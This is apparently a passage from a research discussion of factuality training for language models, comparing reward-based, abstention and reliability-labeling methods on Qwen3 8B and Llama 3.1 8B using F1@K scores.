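Luo and colleagues trained models with both the VERISCORE reward and the no-contradiction reward, then measured F1@K on five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| To abstain when unsure | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| VERISCORE reward | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| No-contradiction reward | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.1 | 71.8 |

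Both rewards helped Llama but made almost no difference to Qwen. The recall term in F1@K doesn't explain why, because F1@K calculated from the earlier biography counts for Qwen improves clearly at any realistic *K*. At *K* = 32, it rises from 0.28 to 0.38. The two studies probably trained the model differently, which suggests that the benefit of the no-contradiction reward depends heavily on the set-up.

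Luo and colleagues' own method trains the model without a reward. The model learns to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then to base its answer on the reliable steps. The training labels depend on the share of claims in each step that a web search supports, so claims without evidence count against a step. The method shortened Qwen3 8B's answers by 63 percent while raising its F1@K, so most of the deleted text probably contained few supported claims.

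Abstention scores low largely because an answer that only declines to respond has no supported claims and so gets an F1@K of zero. A claim-level rate that excludes refusals could have shown the same training as an improvement.
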